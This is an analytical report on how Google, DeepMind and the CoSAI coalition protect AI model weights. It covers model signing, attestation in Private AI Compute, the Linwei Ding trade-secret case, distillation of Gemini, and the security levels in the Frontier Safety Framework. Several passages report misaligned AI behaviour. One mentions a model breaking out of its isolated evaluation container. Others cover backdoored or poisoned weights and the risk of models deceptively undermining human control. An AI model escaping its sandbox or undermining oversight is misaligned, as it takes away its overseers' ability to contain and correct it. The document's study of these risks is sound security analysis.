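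*Mission and Scope* lists "responsible scaling policies" among the risk governance workstream's proposed deliverables. In the AI industry, this phrase usually means a developer's commitment to add safeguards as its models become more capable, as in DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. CoSAI does not explain whether it means the same thing, and its July 2026 list of publications contains no such policy. The group has instead worked on the Risk Map, the division of duties between companies, and the security of AI-written code. Cisco donated its Project CodeGuard for the code security work in February 2026.

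Agents have become the coalition's main subject. Three of the six publications in the July 2026 list are about them, including the guide to the Model Context Protocol, a common way to connect models to tools and data. In August 2026 CoSAI recommended in a post that companies treat an agent like an insider threat. The post opens with a case from Anthropic's system card for its Mythos Preview model, in which a researcher learned from an unexpected email that the model he was evaluating had broken out of the isolated container it ran in. The comparison also applies to an agent that can access the storage where a developer keeps its model weights.

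### How model signing works

An attacker who breaks into a public model hub could replace a model's weights with a version that behaves normally except in a few chosen situations. A hospital that downloaded the model would be unlikely to discover this by asking it questions. Google (2023) was already promoting signatures as a defence and used PoisonGPT as its example. In that demonstration, researchers edited an open model to state a false fact and uploaded it under a name resembling the original developer's.

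CoSAI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) recommends a signing format from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), another industry group. The process has six steps:

1. The developer runs each file of the model through a hash function, which turns any file into a short string of characters. Changing a single weight produces a completely different string. For extremely large models, the software can hash portions of a file separately to save time.
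2. The developer puts all the hashes into one list, called a manifest. It covers the weights and also the other files that the model needs, such as its configuration.
3. The developer signs the manifest with a private key. Other people can check the signature but cannot produce it without the key.
4. The developer publishes the signature next to the model, as a separate file, so that the method works for any model format.
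5. The user checks that the signature is valid and that it belongs to someone they trust.
6. The user hashes the downloaded files again and compares the results with the manifest. If any hash differs, the check fails.

The last step will detect an attacker's changes to the weights. If the attacker also changes the manifest to match the new weights, the signature will no longer be valid, and if they sign the new manifest with their own key, it will show the wrong identity. The attacker could still succeed by stealing the developer's key. The format therefore also supports Sigstore, a system that issues certificates that expire quickly, so there is no long-lived key to steal.

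CoSAI advises developers to sign a model as early as possible, because a malicious employee could alter it between the end of training and its release. Users should check the model immediately after downloading it and ideally again just before loading it into memory. OpenSSF also recommends checking it whenever a developer uses it as the starting point for another model.

A signature can carry other claims, for example that the developer trained the model on a particular dataset or that the model reached a certain score on a test. CoSAI describes three levels of maturity. At the first, a company signs individual models. At the second, it links the signatures so that a user can trace a fine-tuned model back to its parent. At the third, it attaches structured records of how it made the model, and its software can automatically reject models that break company policy. Since March 2025, NVIDIA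 has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue.

Google has played a large part in this work. Two of the paper's five editors work at Google, and earlier that year Google (2025) announced that it planned to develop signatures into full tamper-proof records through CoSAI.

CoSAI overstates the benefit of signing models in places. It claims that signing "completely" eliminates the risk of a compromised distributor altering a model, but this holds only for users who check the signature. A model with a valid signature can also be unsafe, for example if someone poisoned its training data before the developer signed it. CoSAI acknowledges that signing cannot guarantee performance, fairness or robustness, and tells developers to test for these separately.

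### Why a signature does not stop copying

A thief who copies the weights gets the same files, so the hashes match and the signature is valid. The signature doesn't encrypt the weights or limit who can run them. The thief can leave the signature file behind and use software that doesn't check for it. Signing may even help a thief sell the weights, because the buyer can use the signature to confirm that they are genuine.

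CoSAI lists protection of intellectual property among the benefits of model signing for developers, and claims that signing lets them detect unauthorised distribution. Its example is a company that releases a model and falsely attributes it to another developer. If that developer signs all its models, the missing signature shows that the attribution is false. This defends against impersonation, but someone who has stolen a model will usually want to hide where it came from.

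The hashes do have some use after a leak. If an unaltered copy appears on a public website, the developer can confirm that it is the same model by comparing its hashes with the manifest. But a little further training would change the weights and therefore the hashes, and if the thief keeps the copy on a private server, the developer has nothing to compare.

### The donation of SAIF material

The charter described SAIF as separate from the coalition and left Google free to contribute work from it later. On 16 September 2025, OASIS Open's *Google Donates Secure AI Framework (SAIF) Data to Coalition for Secure AI* (2025) announced that Google had donated SAIF data, including the Risk Map, which became the CoSAI Risk Map. CoSAI's website gives the same date and description. Google mentioned the donation again three weeks later as part of SAIF 2.0.

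Some later accounts describe the donation incorrectly. *CoSAI* (2026), an online reference page, dates it to 2024 and includes the SAIF Risk Assessment in it. OASIS Open mentions the Risk Assessment as one of SAIF's practical tools, not as part of the donation. The confusion may come from an October 2024 post in which Adkins and Venables launched the Risk Assessment and gave an update on CoSAI.

Google's statements differ slightly on how much of SAIF it contributed. In the press release, Adkins speaks of "contributing this framework", which sounds like all of SAIF. Elsewhere, the release refers to data from SAIF, and Google Cloud later wrote of "SAIF components". These narrower descriptions are probably accurate, since the Risk Map is the only item OASIS Open names, and Google still publishes SAIF on its own website.

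The donation lets other companies change the map. A special interest group in the risk governance workstream develops it, and CoSAI has promised to keep updating it as new threats appear. CoSAI's version may therefore come to differ from Google's.

### What CoSAI advises on keeping weights secret

Advice on protecting weights from theft would fit most naturally in the supply chain workstream, but neither of its two papers has a section on it. The signing paper is about detecting changes. CoSAI's *Establish Risks and Controls for the AI Supply Chain, V 1.0* (2025) is much broader, but its eight tables of threats contain 36 entries, none of which is the theft of a model or its weights. One entry is "Model Weight Tampering", for which CoSAI recommends cryptographic signatures and access controls on storage.

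Model theft comes up only in passing. CoSAI warns that misconfigured cloud infrastructure could give outsiders access to a model's parameters, and that poor network controls could help attackers "targeting model extraction or data exfiltration". It adds that failed security controls on a company's own servers can lead to unauthorised access to models. It doesn't follow these warnings with measures designed to prevent weights from being stolen.

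Several of its general recommendations would still make theft harder. Companies should strictly limit and monitor access to models, give each person and program only the permissions it needs, and grant some of them only for as long as needed. They should also keep logs that an intruder cannot alter without being detected. RAND's lists for SL3 and SL4 add measures designed specifically to prevent copying of the weights.

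In the supply chain paper, CoSAI also criticises SAIF and two similar frameworks, from Microsoft and the research organisation MITRE. It argues that they mostly deal with threats to models already in use and pay too little attention to where models come from and whether anyone has altered them. This is somewhat unfair to SAIF, whose Risk Map covers data poisoning and tampering with a model's code or weights during development. The criticism is again about tampering and does not cover secrecy. The approved paper also still contains an editor's note asking for a missing reference.

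CoSAI clearly treats model theft as a risk in its own right only in the Risk Map that Google donated. The map still has its entry on model exfiltration, which CoSAI has matched to techniques in MITRE's ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems. Those techniques include both stealing files and extracting a model through its public interface. Google's original map treats these as separate risks, which is more helpful to a company choosing defences.

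## How Google says it protects its own models, and two ways its technology has been taken

### Google's statements about its own weights

One of Google's voluntary commitments to the White House in 2023 was to invest in safeguards for "proprietary and unreleased model weights", including safeguards against insiders. In an account of its progress, Google said it had launched a general framework for secure AI, apparently SAIF, and was developing open source tools for model security, along with internal standards and technical controls for models across the company.

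Google wants these controls to guarantee the provenance, integrity and confidentiality of its models. Signatures and supply chain records help with provenance (where a model came from) and integrity. Only confidentiality is about theft, and outsiders can't tell from such a general promise how many employees can read the weights or which attackers Google expects to stop.

Google's advice to cloud customers is more concrete. Chuvakin and Stone point out that a model reaches users through a software deployment pipeline, like any other program, so companies should secure the code and check the supply chain. For training data, they suggest access lists, encryption, controls on staff devices and, in some cases, limits on physical access to servers. This advice is weak evidence of how Google protects Gemini, its own main family of models, though all of these measures would be sensible there too.

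### The statement for the 2023 AI Safety Summit

The UK government encouraged frontier developers to publish their safety policies before the AI Safety Summit it hosted on 1 and 2 November 2023. It published a paper on good practice, *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023), on 27 October. Google DeepMind was one of six companies that published a policy, according to the government's *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*.

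AGORA, an online archive of AI governance documents, includes a short summary of DeepMind's statement in its entry *2023 UK AI Safety Summit Response (Google DeepMind)* (2023). The summary covers a Responsible AI Council, evaluations, red teaming and information sharing, but does not mention weights. Software wrote the summary and no editor had reviewed it, so the omission is poor evidence that DeepMind did not address weights.

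### Controls on staff, buildings and devices

A criminal case provides a more detailed picture of Google's internal security. In the US Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025) against Linwei Ding, a former Google software engineer, prosecutors describe how the company protects its trade secrets:

- **Buildings:** Google has guards across its campus and cameras at most entrances. Employees need a badge to enter, and some floors are open only to certain staff.
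- **Devices and accounts:** Each device has to identify itself before it can join the corporate network, and employees use two-factor authentication.
- **Data transfers:** A data loss prevention system monitors and logs certain transfers into and out of the network. Google also logs employees' uploads to services such as Google Drive and Dropbox.
- **Suspicious behaviour:** Google collects badge records, login addresses and authentication logs in one database, which software and human analysts check regularly. If someone badges into an office while their account logs in from another place, the system generates an "Impossible Location Signal" and alerts the security team.
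- **Travel:** Google automatically limits network access for employees visiting certain countries, including China, North Korea and Iran.
- **Need to know:** Only employees whose work relates to certain sensitive information can see it.

Employees also sign a confidentiality agreement and a code of conduct, and take regular security training.

Together these measures resemble the insider threat programme that RAND requires at SL3, although SL3 also limits what authorised staff can do with the weights. But the description comes from prosecutors, who had a reason to present Google's security favourably, because US law protects a trade secret only if its owner took reasonable measures to keep it secret. They were also describing how Google protects confidential information in general, and it may guard its weights more strictly.

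### How Private AI Compute checks which code may run

Google's phones can run small AI models but need a data centre for larger ones. Google's Private AI Compute sends requests for the larger models to the cloud and is meant to keep the user's data as private as if it had stayed on the phone. Google hired the security consultancy NCC Group to review the system. *Private AI Compute in the Cloud* (Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues, 2025) describes the design and summarises NCC Group's findings.

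A request passes through the system roughly as follows:

1. The phone encrypts the request and sends it to a frontend server. A relay hides the phone's internet address, which makes it harder to target a particular person.
2. The frontend server cannot decrypt the request alone. The key is in a separate system called Keystore, which uses it only if the server has a valid token.
3. Borg Prime, the central system that manages all tasks on Google's network, issues the token. First it checks a signed report from the server's hardware showing exactly which software is running. This check is called remote attestation.
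4. Another server chooses a machine with Google's own AI chips, called Tensor Processing Units (TPUs), to run the model.
5. A further set of servers checks the answer against Google's policies and sends it back towards the phone.

The servers around the TPUs run in enclaves. An enclave is an isolated part of a computer whose contents the processor protects even from the software that controls the rest of the machine.

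Suppose a dishonest administrator replaces the frontend software with a version that secretly copies messages. The hardware report would show the change, so Borg Prime would not issue a token and Keystore would not decrypt anything. To succeed, the administrator would also have to compromise Borg Prime, Keystore or the TPU hardware. According to Anderson and colleagues, each has its own procedures to stop a single insider from compromising it.

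### What the NCC Group review covered

Ten consultants spent 100 person-days on the project in 2025, 85 on the technical review and 15 on the public report. Of the 85, they spent 21 on the overall architecture, 20 on encryption and attestation, and 44 on other components, including the relay and the frontend's source code.

The review covered neither the confidential computing platform, which uses technology from the chip maker AMD, nor the phone apps that use the service. The platform's exclusion is important because the privacy of the design depends heavily on enclaves. NCC Group also noted some limits in its coverage of individual components but considered it reasonable overall.

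The consultants found several flaws. An attacker who measured the timing of traffic through the relay might be able to identify users under particular conditions, though NCC Group rated the chance of exploiting this as low. Other flaws could let an attacker make the service unavailable. The consultants also found a weakness in how the encryption protocol records a session, but could not determine how exploitable it was. Google replied that it was working on the findings and that it considered the timing attack theoretical, because traffic from many users makes it hard to match a request to a person.

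Anderson and colleagues concluded that Google had robustly limited the risk to users' data "unless Google, as a whole organization, decides" to expose it. They consider this exception unavoidable because the chips have to process readable data, so whoever designs the chips could build in a way to copy it. Techniques for computing on encrypted data are far too slow for modern AI models.

Outsiders can check a little of this, because Google publishes a hash of each program that the service's servers run. It also plans to let experts inspect the attestation evidence.

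### Why protecting users' data is a different aim

Private AI Compute is meant to keep a user's messages private from everyone else, including Google's own administrators. This is a different purpose from weight security, which is meant to protect Google's property from theft. A dishonest employee who copied a model from storage would not have exposed any messages, so Google could still keep the service's privacy promise to users.

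Google also has to handle model weights differently from user messages. The service keeps messages in memory as briefly as possible and never writes them to a disk, but Google has to store weights permanently and load them onto many machines. No employee needs to read a user's private messages, but researchers need to work with the weights when they train and test a model. They can do this through restricted software, but banning all staff access would stop the work.

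Some of the controls that protect users' data could also help protect model weights. NCC Group checked the rules on where the service's servers may send data, and those rules could also hinder someone trying to move weights out. Two people must approve opening a crash report, which can contain whatever was in memory when a program failed. The attestation checks would make it harder to run a program designed to copy the model. But NCC Group judged these controls by what they do for users' data. A model's weights also exist outside the service, for example in the checkpoints that Google saves during training.

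With Private AI Compute, Google has shown that it can run technology related to SL4's confidential computing in a real product, but not that it protects Gemini's weights this way throughout training, storage and use.

### What Linwei Ding took

Ding joined Google in May 2019 and worked on software for its AI data centres. His job included making graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips most of the industry uses for AI, run efficiently. This work gave him authorised access to confidential information about the hardware and software.

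From 21 May 2022 to 2 May 2023, he periodically uploaded confidential material to a personal Google Cloud account. He copied text from Google's files into the notes app on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded those. The US Department of Justice says this helped him avoid immediate detection.

The known scale of the theft grew during the case. The US Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2024) cited more than 500 files, and the 2025 version cited more than 1,000. At trial, prosecutors presented evidence of more than 2,000 pages of confidential information, according to the department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*.

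The 2025 charges divide the trade secrets into seven categories. Three concern the design of TPUs and the software that runs them. Two cover Google's GPU machines and their software, and two cover a custom network card that moves data quickly between machines. According to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026), some of the chip designs were meant to give Google an advantage over Amazon and Microsoft and make it less dependent on Nvidia.

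None of the seven categories consists of model weights. Prosecutors did not itemise everything else in the 1,000 or more files, so the charges alone do not rule out the theft of weights. It is very unlikely, though, because copying text into a notes app works for design documents but is impractical for the terabytes of numbers in a frontier model.

The stolen material describes how to build and run the machines that train models. A company could not use it to run Gemini, but one with enough money and engineers might use it to build a better data centre. In that respect, the case is closer to the theft of designs, which Brass-Gershovich and colleagues discuss, than to the theft of weights.

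### How Google found out

Less than a month after the first upload, the head of Rongshu, a young Chinese technology company, began emailing Ding. Rongshu offered him a job as chief technology officer at about $14,800 a month, plus a bonus and shares. He was in China from October 2022 to March 2023 and joined meetings to raise money for Rongshu. By the end of May 2023 he had founded his own Chinese company, Zhisuan, which planned to develop software for managing AI data centres. Prosecutors say he did not tell Google about either company.

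Google discovered the theft in stages:

- **2 December 2023:** Ding uploaded more files to a second personal account while he was in China. This time Google detected it.
- **8 December:** He told a Google investigator that he wanted the files as evidence of his work and had no plans to leave. He signed a statement that he had deleted all his copies of non-public information, without mentioning the earlier uploads.
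- **26 December:** He resigned, having already booked a one-way flight to Beijing for 7 January.
- **29 December:** Google learned that he had presented Zhisuan to investors in Beijing in November. It suspended his network access, locked his laptop and searched his activity history, where it found the uploads from 2022 and 2023.
- **4 January 2024:** Google's security staff collected his laptop and phone from his home. The FBI searched the home two days later.

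Google found the main theft about nineteen months after it began. Camera footage also showed that another employee had scanned Ding's badge on three days in December when Ding was in China, making it look as if he was in the office. The employee told Google that Ding had asked for this.

According to the US Department of Justice, Ding downloaded the stolen trade secrets to his own computer less than two weeks before he resigned. He had already signed a statement promising Google that he no longer had the files.

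### The verdict and the sentence

Ding's first indictment, in March 2024, contained four counts of trade secret theft. The second, in February 2025, contained seven counts of theft and seven of economic espionage, which requires that the defendant intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government. In January 2026, after an 11-day trial in San Francisco, a jury convicted him on all 14 counts.

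Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer's Intent* (2026) quotes the defence's argument that Ding "never used them, he never transferred them, he never tried to sell them". Prosecutors had stronger evidence about his business plans, including a document he had circulated about Zhisuan's experience with Google's platform, which the company would "replicate and upgrade". In June 2026 Judge Vince Chhabria refused to overturn the theft convictions, citing overwhelming evidence that Ding meant to benefit himself and Zhisuan, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial* (2026).

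The connection to the Chinese state was much weaker. Prosecutors relied on a presentation in which Ding cited China's AI policies, his application to a government talent programme and Zhisuan's plans to sell to government bodies. On 20 August 2026 Chhabria threw out all seven espionage convictions. In the passage quoted in MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026), he noted that there was no sign that Ding's Chinese colleagues worked for the government or that Ding intended to give it the secrets. The evidence suggested only that Ding wanted "to make money off the Chinese government", and that he developed this intention between September and December 2023, months after the thefts in the charges.

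Chhabria sentenced Ding on 1 September to one year in prison less a day, followed by two years of supervised release. Miller (2026), in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, also reports nearly $190,000 in restitution and a $2,500 fine. The standard range was zero to six months, which the judge thought too low for the seriousness of the crime, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*

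### What the theft shows about the controls

The controls that prosecutors describe did not all fail in the same way.

| Control | What happened |
|---|---|
| Access only for staff who need it | Ding's job gave him legitimate access |
| Monitoring and logging of transfers | Google caught the December 2023 upload, but found the earlier ones only when it searched his history |
| Comparing badge and login locations | A colleague scanned Ding's badge while he was away; prosecutors do not say whether this caused an alert |
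| Limits on network access from China | Ding still managed to upload files from there |
| Confidentiality agreement | Ding signed it and broke it |

The logs were good enough to reconstruct the theft and help convict him, but evidence found after model weights were copied would come too late to protect them. Weight security has to stop the copying or interrupt it early.

At sentencing, the judge called the crime a "systematic, brazen effort", as quoted in Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*. In August he had called it "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. If the August description is fair, it is worrying that the uploads went unnoticed for so long, because a trained agent would probably have been more careful.

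One case can reveal only so much about how Google protects its weights today. Ding took documents, which are small and have to be read by many engineers. A very large weight file is harder to move unnoticed, and Google can restrict access to it more tightly. He also took most of the documents before Google published SAIF in June 2023, and long before DeepMind added measures against insiders as Security Level 2+ in 2026. Google may have fixed the weaknesses he used. The case does show that Google had an insider problem of the kind RAND warned about, and that need-to-know access and logging were not enough to prevent it.

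### Distillation of Gemini

Someone can also take Google's technology without an employee's help. Google's threat intelligence group has reported attempts to distil Gemini. An ordinary customer with a valid account can attempt this without access to confidential files.

More broadly, the White House has accused China of "industrial-scale model distillation" and promised to share intelligence with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, according to The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand*. Sharing could help if a copier spreads its questions across several companies' models, since each company would see only part of the activity. But accusing a country does not establish who sent the questions or whether they obtained a useful copy of Gemini. The Ding case is also a reason for caution, because a Chinese company that benefits from copying is not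 necessarily working for the Chinese government.

Badges, attestation and restricted storage would not stop distillation, so Google has to rely on query limits and account monitoring. These measures could also hinder researchers, who may send thousands of similar questions when testing a model.

Privacy can make this detection harder. A service like Private AI Compute prevents Google's staff from reading requests or easily connecting them to a person. This protects users but leaves less evidence of copying. The problem is probably small for a service built into phones, since someone collecting answers in bulk would find a developer interface more convenient.

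A detected attempt shows that Google's monitoring worked that time, but not how many other attempts the monitoring missed. It also provides no evidence about the security of Gemini's weights.

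## The security levels in DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework

SAIF tells organisations to match protection to the stakes but leaves them to work out how much protection a dangerous model needs. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (FSF) lists abilities that could lead to severe harm and recommends a security level for the weights of a model that has them. Google DeepMind's website lists four versions of the framework, the latest being 3.1, from 17 April 2026. The recommended levels have changed little since February 2025, but the definitions and measures behind them have changed a good deal.

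### How a test result leads to a security level

To set a Critical Capability Level (CCL), DeepMind works out the main ways a model could lead to severe harm in a field such as biological weapons. It then picks out the minimum abilities the model would need. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026) describes what happens next:

1. Before a new frontier model's first release outside Google, testers run "early warning evaluations" built around specific threats. They give the model tools and extra computing power, so that the results reflect what a determined user could get out of it.
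2. They check whether the model has crossed an alert threshold, which Google sets a little below the CCL. The threshold can draw on expert judgement as well as test scores.
3. If it has, Google works out how close the model is to the CCL and writes a response plan, bringing in outside experts "as needed". If the model turns out to be a long way off, Google may simply move the threshold.
4. A model that reaches the CCL should get two kinds of protection. Security mitigations guard the weights against theft and tampering, and the recommended level applies to these. Deployment mitigations, such as refusal training and account monitoring, limit what people can do with the model once they have access to it.
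5. Google decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

When Google updates a model it has already assessed, it first checks whether the new version has improved enough to need another full assessment.

For misuse risks, Google requires the deployment mitigations only when it releases a model externally. The security condition also covers further development, which makes sense because someone can steal the weights before any customer has used the model.

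The timing of the tests is less suited to protecting weights. The full assessment comes before the first external release, but by then the weights and many checkpoints are already in storage. Google says it also runs parts of the process during development and applies some mitigations before a model reaches a CCL. Otherwise, its advance notice comes from the alert threshold, which the glossary describes as only "marginally earlier" than the CCL. That might leave enough time to give fewer people access to the weights, but hardly enough to install new hardware in a data centre. Google DeepMind's *Updating the Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) warned that building the necessary security would take time.

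Google judges whether its models have reached the CCLs for AI research partly by how much they are speeding up its own work. It reasons that outsiders may try much harder than its testers to get dangerous help from a model, but that nobody is likely to put much more effort into AI research than Google does. This is a sensible use of inside information, but it makes these thresholds harder for others to check than a published test score would be.

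### Version 1.0: concrete measures with no models assigned to them

DeepMind published the first version of the framework on 17 May 2024, thirteen days before RAND announced its final report on weight security. At the time, Google DeepMind (2024) considered the risks beyond the capabilities of existing models and aimed to fully implement the framework by early 2025.

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0* sets out its own five security tiers and lists rough equivalents from an interim report RAND published in 2023.

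| Tier | Aim | Example measures | Rough RAND equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Industry standard security | Multifactor authentication, basic access controls, red-team tests | None given |
| 1 | Limit access to the raw weights of the most valuable models | Locked-down storage for models and checkpoints; separation of development models from those in use | Level 3 |
| 2 | Stop most staff from reaching the weights on their own | Software changes that block such access outside the core research team, with exceptions for business need | Levels 3 to 4 |
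| 3 | Prevent theft by, or through the accounts of, developers who still have such access | Hardened, tamper-resistant workstations with extra logging | Level 4 |
| 4 | Keep weights away from people altogether in most cases | Google's own AI chips with confidential computing; dedicated hardware for valuable models | Level 5 |

AGORA's plain-text copy, Google DeepMind (2024), appears to put tier 1 at RAND level "3.5", but the 5 is a footnote number.

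The tiers are unusually concrete. For example, an auditor could check whether developers can open the weights only on a hardened workstation. DeepMind also defined seven Critical Capability Levels (CCLs) for dangerous capabilities in autonomy, biological weapons, cyberattacks and AI research, but left matching them to tiers for a later version.

Version 1.0 also gave numerical testing intervals, which no later version does. DeepMind aimed to test its models each time their "effective compute" grew sixfold and after every three months of fine-tuning. Effective compute combines model size, the amount of data, computing power and improvements in algorithms into one measure. By DeepMind's rough estimate, a sixfold increase meant a model about 2 to 2.5 times as large. The tests were meant to flag a model while it was still at least one such increase away from the CCL.

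If a model triggered the warning before the right protection was ready, DeepMind "would put on hold" further development or deployment, or add other safeguards, such as more precise tests, to ensure the model did not reach the CCL without adequate security. In version 2.0, a response plan "may involve" a pause. Versions 3.0 and 3.1 do not mention a pause, but they still allow further development of a model that has reached a CCL only if Google considers its security adequate.

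### Version 2.0: the switch to RAND's scale

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* (2025) replaced the five tiers with RAND's security levels and, for the first time, recommended one for each misuse critical capability level (CCL). Google DeepMind said these recommendations would show where the strongest protection was needed while leaving room for access and innovation.

The recommendations in version 2.0 are lower than a reader of version 1.0 might have expected, if they assumed that every CCL would call for at least tier 1. DeepMind's own rough conversion equated tier 1 with RAND level 3. Version 2.0 recommends only SL2 for models that could help with weapons of mass destruction or serious cyberattacks, which would fall between the old tiers 0 and 1. DeepMind broke no promise, because it had never assigned the tiers to any CCL, and the conversion used RAND's interim scale.

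DeepMind also removed the CCL for autonomy, which covered models able to acquire resources and run copies of themselves on rented hardware. It considered SL2 adequate for misuse of such a model. It moved most of the more advanced risk to a new section on deceptive alignment, the risk that an AI system deliberately undermines human control. For that risk, DeepMind proposed automated monitoring of the model's reasoning and set no security level for the weights.

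### The recommended levels in all four versions

The table groups similar CCLs together, because Google renamed or redefined most of them between versions. CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.

| Ability | 1.0 (May 2024) | 2.0 (February 2025) | 3.0 (September 2025) | 3.1 (April 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help with CBRN weapons | Two CCLs for biological weapons only, no level | 2 | 2 | 2+ |
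| Automating cyberattacks on poorly defended targets | No level | 2 | No separate CCL | No separate CCL |
| Help with severe cyberattacks | No level | 2 | 2 | 2+ |
| Harmful manipulation | No CCL | No CCL | 2 | 2+ |
| Accelerating AI research | No level | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Automating AI research | No level | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Acquiring resources and running copies of itself | No level | CCL removed; 2 considered adequate for misuse | No CCL | No CCL |
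| Undermining human control | No CCL | Two CCLs, no level | Two illustrative CCLs, no level | Tracked level only, no number |

Google presents these security levels as the minimum for the whole industry and says that its own security may often be stronger. It also keeps several exceptions that allow security below these levels.

The definitions matter as much as the numbers because they determine when a level applies. In version 2.0, the CCL for help with cyberattacks required a cost reduction "of an order of magnitude or more" compared with 2024 technology. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.0* (2025) instead refers to enough help with high-impact attacks to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale". The newer definition is closer to what people worry about, but experts could more easily disagree about whether a model meets it.

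The CCL for accelerating AI research changed more significantly. Version 1.0 covered a model that "could" significantly speed up research, for example by making algorithms improve three times as fast. Version 2.0 covered one that "can or has been used" to do so, for example by doubling the 2020–2024 pace. Since version 3.0, the model must have "been used" to accelerate AI development, resulting in progress substantially faster than historical rates. Google therefore recommends Level 3 for a model that has already had this effect. If Google waited for the CCL before strengthening security, the weights would have weaker protection while the model's value was becoming clear. Avoiding this depends on the alert threshold working well.

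Version 3.1 also introduced Tracked Capability Levels, which are lower thresholds for abilities that could cause significant but not severe harm. One covers CBRN weapons. The general rule refers to a recommended security level for this threshold, but Google does not give one. The other covers a model with enough stealth and situational awareness that Google cannot rule out that it could significantly undermine human control. For this threshold, Google only has to judge that security is "adequate".

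### Security Level 2+ and the levels above it

Google created Security Level 2+ by adding measures against insiders and "well-resourced non-state external actors" to RAND's SL2. DeepMind did little to publicize it. A note on version 3.1, in a post about the previous version (Google DeepMind, 2025), covers the tracked levels and the more detailed risk process but not the higher security level. Trade press coverage, such as *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI* (Rijo, 2026), came five months later.

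Google gives six examples of the additional measures:

- teams dedicated to insider risk;
- background checks and identity verification for staff with sensitive access;
- reviews of training data for signs of tampering;
- sandboxes, or isolated environments, for processing untrusted inputs;
- advanced red-teaming that simulates well-resourced attackers, including advanced persistent threat groups, which are skilled intruders who stay hidden in a network for long periods;
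- active searches for intruders, with staff ready to respond at any hour.

Among these measures, reviewing training data mainly protects a model against sabotage rather than theft. This fits a wider change in version 3.1, where Google extended its security aim from preventing theft to preventing unauthorised modification as well. Background checks are not a new measure, since Google lists them elsewhere in the same document among its baseline controls against employees who might misuse a model's dangerous abilities.

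The insider risk teams look like the most useful addition. Linwei Ding had worked at Google for three years when he began uploading its files, so a background check at hiring would have been too early to reveal his plans. A team that looked for unusual behaviour might have noticed his secret job and his uploads sooner. In *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a member of the AI governance group GovAI also welcomes the new level, because insider threats are increasingly recognised as a serious risk for frontier AI companies.

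For Levels 3 and 4, Google gives only brief lists of what it may add:

| Level | Possible additions |
|---|---|
| 3 | Prevent anyone from accessing the weights alone, harden infrastructure and prevent data exfiltration |
| 4 | Isolate the weights, improve data centre security, harden infrastructure further and reduce the number of places where an attacker could get in |

This makes 2+ hard to interpret. RAND designed SL3 to stop OC3 attackers, which include insiders and well-resourced non-state groups. Google uses 2+ to "address risks" from these attackers but does not claim that it would stop them. One important difference between 2+ and SL3 is how they treat access by a single person. SL3 can limit staff to copy-resistant software because, RAND argues, most work with weights does not require staff to read them freely. Google likewise waits until Level 3 to prevent one person from accessing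 the weights alone. Under 2+, a trusted researcher might still be able to copy the weights without anyone else's approval, and Google would depend on its monitoring to catch it.

The baseline to which the "plus" is added has also become less clear. Version 3.0 listed possible measures for Level 2 in a footnote, such as secure model storage, physical security and protection for staff devices. Google dropped this list from version 3.1, so readers now have to consult RAND to find out what Level 2 involves.

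### Why help with CBRN weapons gets Level 2+

Google recommends level 2+ for a model that would help "low to medium resourced actors" enough to cause additional harm on a severe scale. It argues that some of these weapons are hard to defend against, so a leak of the weights could be highly damaging. But the people the model would help most are unlikely to be as good at stealing weights as an OC3 group.

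The second part of this argument works only if the people who steal the weights are also the ones who use them. Suppose a criminal group steals the weights to sell them, and a buyer posts them online. A small extremist group could then download the model without breaking into anything. Google's argument about who can steal the weights leaves out this case, even though its own word "leak" covers it. The size of a frontier model offers a little protection, since a poorly funded group may lack the hardware to run it. But the group could rent computers, or the thief could run the model and sell access.

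The argument also became weaker over time. In version 2.0 it concerned only "low-resourced" actors, who are unlikely to steal model weights. Version 3.0 extended it to medium-resourced actors without defining "medium-resourced". RAND's OC3 category includes terrorist organisations and covers operations costing up to $1 million, so a medium-resourced group might not fall far below that category.

When Google raised the level from 2 to 2+, it left this reasoning almost unchanged. The text still explains why security against OC3 groups is unnecessary, even though level 2+ adds measures against much the same groups. Google gives a better reason for the increase in the change log, which is to protect against non-state actors and insiders. This protection would cover the criminal group in the example, regardless of who uses the weapon.

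### Why cyberattacks and manipulation get the same level

Google acknowledges that "well-resourced state actors" might want a model that can help with cyberattacks, but it recommends only level 2+ security because automated defences and social adaptation could limit the damage after a theft. It concludes that stronger security would probably not be worth the harm to innovation.

Google made the argument in more detail in version 2.0. A model at this level could help fairly well-resourced attackers hit critical infrastructure at lower cost, which might lead to more such attacks. But defenders could use similar models to find and fix weaknesses. The net harm from losing the weights was therefore "ambiguous", which was a reason against expensive security.

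This is a reasonable argument about the long run, but much of the harm could come earlier. An attacker can use a new weakness as soon as a model finds it, while a hospital may take months to update old software. Google also expects society to adapt "as a response to exfiltration", which is difficult if nobody notices the theft. An intelligence agency that stole the weights would have good reason to hide it.

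The argument for 2+ would be stronger if defenders already had broad access to a comparable model and Google could detect a theft quickly. Google makes neither a condition of the lower level. It is right that strict security slows research by limiting how freely researchers can work with the weights. But it doesn't estimate the slowdown or compare it with the possible harm from a theft, so it is hard to judge whether 2+ strikes the right balance.

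The reasoning about harmful manipulation is similar but easier to accept. Google considers this harm slower and thinks society can defend itself against large-scale campaigns. Changing people's beliefs usually takes longer than attacking a power grid, so there should be more time to respond. Google calls its work on this risk exploratory and says the CCL may change substantially.

### Why AI research gets Levels 3 and 4

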